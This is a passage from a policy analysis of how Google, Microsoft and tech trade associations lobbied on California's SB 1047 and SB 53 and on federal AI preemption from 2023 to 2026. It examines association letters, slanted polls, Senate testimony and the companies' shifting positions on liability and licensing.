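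The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz was running an all-out campaign against the bill and had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. The firm shouldn't be treated as speaking for Google, though, since Ramaswamy complained that compliance costs would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech". The Prospect replied that the firm had invested in OpenAI and that one of its founders sat on Meta's board, so it was not fully independent of large companies.

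### Whether the associations spoke for Google and Microsoft

Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the politically active groups that received the most from its US policy team. They include CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, the Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce. Every association that led one of the letters is on the list. The list is for 2025, so it does not prove that Google supported all of them during the SB 1047 debate, but a company rarely joins so many groups in a single year. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* already described the company as a member of the US Chamber.

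Microsoft's list covers the relevant period, the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, and includes associations to which the company paid at least $25,000. Of the groups that led these letters, Microsoft listed only the US Chamber, to which it paid between $500,000 and $999,999. CalChamber was on Microsoft's list for fiscal 2021 but not on this one, so Microsoft had either left or cut its payments below $25,000. The list doesn't include every membership, since it also omits BSA, to which Microsoft belongs.

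Even a confirmed membership is weak evidence of what a company thinks about a particular bill, partly because members may have little control over an association's positions. CalChamber's board of 100 business leaders votes on policy after committees make recommendations. In 2024 its chair came from the health care company Kaiser, and its vice chairs from a gas utility, Disney and a television company. Google could have objected to a sentence about foreign competition without being able to remove it. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions. NetChoice, which signed Chamber of Progress's August letter, also says its members have no vote, according to Pluribus News.

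The companies also distance themselves from the groups they support. Google says on its *Transparency* page that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its entire agenda or its advocacy positions. This claim is convenient but plausible, since Google supports both the libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress and can hardly agree with both on everything.

Microsoft says much the same, but it reviews its memberships every year and will not support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its business interests and policy agenda. Staying in an association therefore suggests that Microsoft finds the group's work acceptable overall. It doesn't suggest that Microsoft agreed with the US Chamber about SB 1047, which was one of many issues the Chamber worked on.

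Anthropic's membership in TechNet was a poor guide to its view of SB 1047. TechNet, which announced Anthropic as a new member before October 2024, had opposed the bill since March and asked Newsom to veto it in September. Anthropic told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Signing a joint letter is better evidence of an organization's views than belonging to a group, but the signatory did not necessarily choose the words. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed the August letter that called mass-casualty weapons a theoretical harm. Nine days later, it signed CalChamber's letter, which described efforts to regulate for AI safety as critical. The Leadership Group presumably wanted a veto and was less concerned with the reasons given for it.

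An executive's seat on an association's governing body ties a company to the association more closely than dues do. Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's U.S. government affairs, was on the board of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in late 2024. Kent Walker, who had presented Google's AI policy proposals in 2023, was on TechNet's executive council by April 2025. Both men would have been well placed to complain if an association had badly misrepresented their company. But the U.S. Chamber's board has dozens of members, and there is no evidence that either man discussed SB 1047 at his association or approved a letter.

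Minutes of a vote, comments on a draft or a company's own registered lobbying position would be much stronger evidence than the associations' letters, and a letter signed by the company would be the best. Without such documents, the associations' letters can show which arguments the industry's lobbyists thought would work, and that Google, at least, kept paying people who made them. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues that such associations are all "rowing in the same direction" against technology regulation, however they present themselves. Her criticism of what companies pay for is fair, but it doesn't show whether Google or Microsoft believed that the danger was theoretical or that SB 1047 would help another country.

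### How pollsters described the bill to voters

CalChamber also commissioned a poll and promoted it just before the final votes in late August. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. His firm, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 people online between August 9 and 12.

Before being asked about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". Finally, they read that some people thought such rules might lead companies to "move out of state or out of the country", taking jobs and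 investment with them. The question did not mention safety tests, weapons, cyberattacks or any other reason to support the bill.

CalChamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. But The Prospect reported that the bill's $100 million floor was higher than the estimated cost of any known model. Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that even early-stage startups routinely exceeded that amount, but it cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors, and companies don't normally spend everything they raise on training one model. The question's description of the bill was also out of date when CalChamber promoted the results, because Wiener had dropped the proposed new regulator three days after the interviews ended.

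Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The poll was a real survey with a slanted question. Its 1,005 interviews were too few for a push poll in the strict sense, which is a campaign that contacts large numbers of voters to change their minds while pretending to survey them. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The Prospect it was surprising that only 46 percent were opposed after such a question.

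The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, got nearly the opposite result. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians on July 9 and found that 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. They too had read that opponents said the bill would "needlessly create red tape and push companies outside of California". But they had also read that powerful AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that developers would be liable only if they had not taken appropriate precautions.

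When AIPI asked separately about the risk of an exodus, 57 percent said California should lead on regulating AI, and 16 percent said it should avoid harsh regulations, which might push companies out. This suggests that the warning did not persuade many people when they also heard a reason for the bill. The two polls also differed in their samples and in what respondents were told about startups, so comparing them does not measure the effect of that one argument.

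AIPI's question was more balanced than CalChamber's, but it still came from one side. The best answer to this criticism is a September poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of the bill. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. In the main question, the opponents' case was that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. The question did not mention companies leaving the state, so the bill's critics did not always consider that their best argument.

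The wording mattered just as much when pollsters asked who should regulate AI. In CalChamber's poll, voters preferred the federal government to the state by 51 percent to 25. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government. Many voters apparently preferred a federal law but did not want to wait indefinitely for one.

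None of the five poll questions that Rosenblatt released was about America's lead in AI or named a foreign rival. Eighty percent of respondents said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry. Eleven days after the interviews ended, CalChamber told the Assembly that other countries might dominate AI.

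## What Google and Microsoft said after the veto, from late 2024 to 2026

After the veto, Google and Microsoft both argued for fewer duties on AI developers than they had accepted in 2023. Microsoft's position changed more. In 2023 it had asked Congress to license the most capable models, but in May 2025 its president warned the Senate against requiring approval before release. Google asked the Trump administration to override state laws on frontier models, and wrote that developers should not be held responsible for what users do with their models.

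Both companies still acknowledged that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they gave the subject little space. In 2025 California passed a much weaker law than SB 1047. Neither company is known to have taken a public position on it, though most of the associations that had opposed SB 1047 objected again.

### Microsoft's statement with Andreessen Horowitz

On November 1, 2024, Microsoft published a joint statement, *AI for startups*, with Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. Satya Nadella and Brad Smith signed for Microsoft, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed for the firm. They wrote that laws on AI harm should "focus on the risk of bad actors misusing AI" and avoid new barriers to business. They wanted regulation only where its benefits outweighed its costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to startups.

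SB 1047 was also largely about misuse, but it put the duties on developers. The four signatories did not specify whether a law about misuse should put duties on developers or only punish attackers, or who should pay if someone misused a model and caused a disaster.

A focus on misuse also leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control, which can happen without anyone misusing a model. In 2023, Microsoft had wanted the law to anticipate this danger. The signatories did not mention it or any other catastrophe.

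The signatories' cost-benefit test is less restrictive than it sounds. Anthropic had applied much the same test to the amended SB 1047 and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The result depends mostly on the likelihood of a catastrophe, which the signatories did not discuss.

They were more definite about open-weight models. They wanted a regulatory framework that "protects open source" and argued that public scrutiny helps people find weaknesses in open models. In 2023, Smith had only asked Congress to consider how licensing would affect such models. Microsoft was now closer to Meta's position on SB 1047, at least in general terms.

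The statement mentions a "new global competition in AI" and the success of American companies, but not China or state laws. It was milder than Andreessen Horowitz's own August letter to Wiener, which named China. A joint statement contains only what both sides can accept, so Microsoft might have said more about safety if it had written alone. Still, Nadella and Smith chose to sign it, and neither had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

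The presidential election was four days later, so Microsoft's emphasis had begun to change before Donald Trump won. The company may have been preparing for a Republican victory.

### Google's advice to the Trump administration

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan meant to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". In its March 13 response, Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm bad regulation could do. It welcomed signs that this was changing under Trump.

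Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. It called regulating these models "properly a federal prerogative" and warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws. Google was now objecting to any state regulating frontier models, whereas the one phrase known from its 2024 letter was a complaint about what SB 1047 would do to California.

Google did want the federal government to do something about dangerous models. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST, its standards institute, could:

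- create voluntary technical tests for major AI risks
- write guidelines for scaling up and securing models responsibly
- research safety benchmarks and safeguards, including ways to make models hard to tamper with
- help private organizations learn to evaluate AI

Google also wanted the government to be able to test frontier models itself for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks, because the government has expertise in those areas that companies lack. By asking for these tests, Google in effect accepted in principle that the dangers were real, since the tests would otherwise have little point. It gave progress toward artificial general intelligence as one reason for new federal efforts.

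The federal tests would be voluntary, however, so if Congress had followed Google's advice exactly, it would have replaced the states' binding rules for frontier models with tests a company could decline. Google did suggest one incentive to take part. A developer would work with its own government on narrow tests of capabilities relevant to national security, and other countries would accept the results instead of requiring their own tests. A company that refused might then have had trouble selling abroad.

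In 2023, Google asked governments to clarify who should be liable for misuse. By 2025, it argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not be responsible for "misuse by customers or end users". Google explained that a developer often cannot see how other companies use its model.

That makes sense for a bank that uses a general-purpose model to screen loan applications. It is less convincing for a model that runs on Google's own servers, where Google can watch for misuse and block users. The principle about control also counts somewhat against Google's conclusion, because a developer controls how it tests a model and whether to release it, and most of SB 1047's duties concerned those decisions. One could accept the principle and still hold a developer liable for careless testing, as Anthropic had proposed in 2024.

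Google also changed its position somewhat on legal thresholds. In its 2023 white paper, it suggested that governments consider thresholds of size or capability above which models would need more oversight. In 2025 it wrote that technical standards were often better than thresholds "in law or policy", because standards could keep up with the technology. It still wanted countries to agree on risk thresholds for frontier models.

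Google wrote that the United States led the world in AI but that its lead was "not assured", and it described "a global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. It had used similar language in 2023, but then it also asked for more safety research and warned only against halting AI development. In 2025 it used the competition as a reason to preempt state laws and avoid burdens on developers. This change in what Google asked for is much better evidence of a shift than its language about a race.

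Google named China only in a section on patents. It said that Chinese organizations held a growing number of American patents, and worried that foreign owners of wrongly granted AI patents could obstruct American companies. The section did not describe a contest with China over powerful AI.

Any company advising this administration had a reason to talk about American dominance, so the tone of Google's comment is weak evidence of what its executives believed. Its requests for preemption and protection from liability are more informative, because both would have had legal effects that benefited Google.

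### Brad Smith's return to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In September 2023 he had told a different Senate committee how to license AI developers. His written testimony for the 2025 hearing, *Winning the AI race*, asked for faster permits for power lines and data centers, more electricians, training in AI skills, funding for basic research and a better export policy. It did not mention catastrophic risk, developer liability or state AI laws.

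Smith repeated his 2023 point about the value of adopting a technology quickly, this time citing ironworking and electricity. He now applied it to a race between the United States and China to supply other countries with AI. He pointed to Huawei as a warning, because the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment had spread through the developing world with the help of government subsidies. Smith saw early signs that China would try the same with AI chips and data centers.

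Smith wanted the administration to drop limits on how many advanced chips countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates could buy, while keeping security rules for the data centers that housed them. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, so it had a commercial interest in this view of the race. But the race he described was mainly about exports, and most of his proposals would not have weakened any safety rule.

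According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), during the senators' questions the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, described SB 1047 as "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, both houses had passed it by large majorities before the veto. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt "a heavy-handed prior approval" process, Sam Altman said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed, and warned that "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels" would slow innovation.

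Smith was warning senators about government approval of AI, which SB 1047 did not require and Microsoft had proposed in 2023. He may have meant only that ordinary AI products should not need approval, and his 2023 plan would not have required it for them. But Cruz had asked about a bill that covered only the most expensive models, and Smith did not make an exception for them.

Smith was less opposed to oversight later in the hearing. Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI comprehensively, or some other form of preemption. Smith did not commit to ten years, but said it would help the industry if the federal government led, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews". This fits with his earlier answer, since a government can review a model without being able to block it, but review alone is a weaker role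 than the one he had wanted for government in 2023.

Smith also said the country needed NIST to set standards, while Altman said only that this could be helpful. Asked about influencing other countries' rules, Smith said the United States "must do something", and gave privacy as an example. Congress had never passed a national privacy law, and many American companies now followed Europe's. Smith used this history to argue that Congress should act, though with a "lightweight" approach, whereas Wiener had used it to argue that California should not wait for Congress.

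When a senator asked how Microsoft checked its AI products, Smith described a board on which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly decided whether a model was safe to deploy, followed by Microsoft's internal review. These procedures may be good, but in 2025 Smith did not repeat Microsoft's 2023 argument that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint alone.

He did acknowledge catastrophic risk once, when asked what should replace the existing limits on chip exports. He said there should be precautions against people using a model to create a pandemic, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon. He did not mention AI escaping human control, which had been prominent in Microsoft's 2023 proposals. At the same hearing, he described a close race with China. Microsoft is not known to have raised catastrophic misuse and the race with China together in 2024.

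### SB 53 as a second test

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to Fortune (2025), Wiener said the new law focused on transparency, while the earlier bill had focused on liability. The Office of the Governor of California still emphasized the state's lead in AI, titling its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

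SB 53 left out most of what had caused the arguments in 2024:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow it; the developer chooses the standard |
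| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Altered copies | Reasonable care required | No express duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
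| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, plus possible damages | $1 million per violation |

A company can break SB 53 by ignoring its own safety plan or lying about it, but it largely decides what the plan contains. The law does not make a developer pay for a catastrophe. A fine of $1 million would be trivial for Google or Microsoft, so the main pressure on them would be the public learning that they had broken a promise.

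SB 53 should have been easy for both companies to accept. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it wrote into law the voluntary commitments of Google and other developers. Anthropic, which supported the bill, pointed out that Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own safety policy. Brookings named both among the five to eight companies covered by the law. But the law added some duties that they had not promised to meet, such as reporting incidents to the state and regularly sending it summaries of the risks from models used internally.

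Neither Google nor Microsoft is among the supporters or opponents that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed for its September 11 hearing. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed. Google and Microsoft were also missing from the committee's June 2024 list, and at least one of them later criticized SB 1047 in a private letter, so their absence in 2025 doesn't show that they were neutral.

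Other evidence is also inconclusive. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest names had put millions into a late campaign against SB 53, but that description does not identify Google or Microsoft. Meta, one of the loudest critics of SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta had objected in 2024 mainly to liability for open models, and SB 53 created no such liability.

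### Why the associations still objected

Nine organizations opposed SB 53. BSA, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and a Los Angeles business federation opposed it outright. CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Google's 2025 list of the groups it supports includes Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. Microsoft belongs to BSA.

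CalChamber and TechNet had softened their positions since 2024, when they opposed SB 1047 outright. BSA had apparently hardened its position. In June 2024 it had opposed SB 1047 unless amended, and it now opposed a much weaker bill outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the latest amendments, which had appeared the week before.

In July, CalChamber and its allies already opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), when the bill was about to gain a requirement for annual audits from 2030. By September, Wiener had removed the audits and the protections for contractors who reported dangers, and had cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked him for the improvements in a joint letter but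 kept their formal position.

They still had several complaints. They thought a $1 million penalty was too much for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have 60 days to fix a violation. They considered the new whistleblower rules unnecessary and the reports on internal models too frequent. They also wanted the law to say that a developer's duties did not extend to models that someone else had substantially modified, although SB 53 imposed no general duty to make those models safe.

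The associations objected most prominently to the law's focus on large companies. They warned about "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", a phrase that CalChamber's coalition had used against SB 1047 in March 2024. Their new example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which they cited because it was small and its models might be dangerous. They did not suggest that China might win a race. Wiener had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which reduced the duties of smaller developers, and the committee listed this among the changes meant to satisfy opponents. It is hard to satisfy a group that objects both to burdens on developers and to exempting some of them, though different opponents may have wanted different things.

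The passages that the committee reproduced from the joint letter contain no warning that companies would leave California or that other countries would dominate AI. The associations had fewer serious complaints once the liability and the ban on dangerous releases were gone, which suggests that their objections to those provisions in 2024 were sincere. But they still opposed the bill. Lobbyists have little reason to drop their opposition while a bill is still changing, since they might gain more from each round of amendments.

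In March, Google had called model cards and technical reports, in which developers describe their models, an industry norm and suggested that governments encourage them. SB 53 lets developers meet some of their reporting duties with such documents. But Google had also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and SB 53 is one. It probably objected more to California imposing the requirements than to the requirements themselves.

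### What happened to the federal alternative

In 2024, OpenAI and the trade associations argued that AI safety was a job for the federal government, which was already working on it. Much of that work depended on President Biden's executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Wiener had warned during the debate that this might happen.

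Republicans in Congress then tried to block state AI laws before there was a federal law to replace them. In May 2025, two weeks after Smith's testimony, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1. When Newsom signed SB 53, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the administration and key Republicans still favored a pause on state AI laws.

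On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to propose a federal law that would override state laws in conflict with the administration's policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so Google still needed Congress or the courts for the preemption it had requested in March.

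Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so passing one would not give Google the single national framework it wanted.

Events therefore support those who doubted that Congress would act soon, including Wiener and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But they don't show that the companies were insincere in arguing for federal rules, because companies do not control Congress and a federal law would have been simpler to follow. The companies' requests are better evidence of what they wanted. Google did not make its request for preemption conditional on binding safety duties, and Smith mentioned no such condition when Cruz asked him about preemption.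 If Congress had done what Google asked, the most dangerous models could have had no binding state or federal safety rules specific to them.

One of the 2026 proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Smith requested something similar in 2023 and warned against it in 2025. If Microsoft takes a position on the bill, it will have to choose between those two views.

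### The two companies in 2026

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but not Microsoft. They alleged that the companies' leaders had broken the law by publicly supporting slower AI development, which they claimed amounted to an agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

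If a Google leader did call for slower development, that was a large change from March 2025, when the company complained about too much attention to risk. But people trying to prove a conspiracy have a reason to read a lot into vague remarks, and the accusation does not establish that Google had adopted a slowdown as its policy. Senior people at Google signed the 2023 extinction statement as individuals, so that did not establish company policy either. The lawsuit also gives executives a reason to say less about slowing down, whatever they believe.

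In November, Microsoft was one of ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with six countries. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

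Microsoft's signature shows that it was still willing to treat AI safety as a shared problem for companies and governments, but it is little evidence of whether Microsoft would accept binding rules again. In some ways the Paris Call was weaker than the commitments both companies had made in Seoul in 2024, which had a deadline and required each company to set limits on severe risks. Google had accepted those commitments, so its missing signature on the Paris Call doesn't show that it had stopped caring about catastrophe. It may have disliked the wording, or preferred not to sign something that the American government had not signed.

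Risk language had returned to the public debate by late 2026, though it may never have left. There is less evidence that it had changed what either company wanted from lawmakers. Google is not known to have withdrawn its request for preemption or its objection to liability for users' misuse, and Microsoft is not known to have revived its licensing plan.

The tables below show each company's position by year. The 2024 entries are limited because little of either company's letter on SB 1047 is public.

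**Google**

| Year | Risk conceded | Regulator preferred | Liability accepted | Rival named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | "Novel risks" from advanced systems | Existing agencies, advised by NIST | Penalties for breaking rules on high-risk systems; asked governments to settle who answers for misuse | None, though it described a global race |
| 2024 | Severe risks, in the Seoul commitments; unknown in its SB 1047 letter | Unknown; criticized California's bill | Unknown | None in the known phrase from its letter |
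| 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, but complained of too much attention to risk | Federal government, with voluntary tests and no state laws on frontier models | For steps a company controls; none for users' misuse | China, only on patents |
| 2026 | Unclear; a lawsuit alleges that its leaders supported a slowdown | No known change; did not sign the Paris Call | No known change | No clear statement known |

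**Microsoft**

| Year | Risk conceded | Regulator preferred | Liability accepted | Rival named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Dangerous capabilities and loss of human control | New federal agency with power to refuse licenses | Developers and deployers each accountable for what they manage | None; referred to "adversaries" |
| 2024 | Severe risks, in the Seoul commitments; only misuse in general, in the November statement | No agency named; rules on misuse, and changes to SB 1047 | Unknown | None; referred to "global competition" |
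| 2025 | Pandemics, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, in one answer | Federal government, with reviews before release but no required approval | Not discussed | China, repeatedly |
| 2026 | Serious incidents, in the Paris Call | Voluntary international commitments; no known return to licensing | No clear statement known | No clear statement known |
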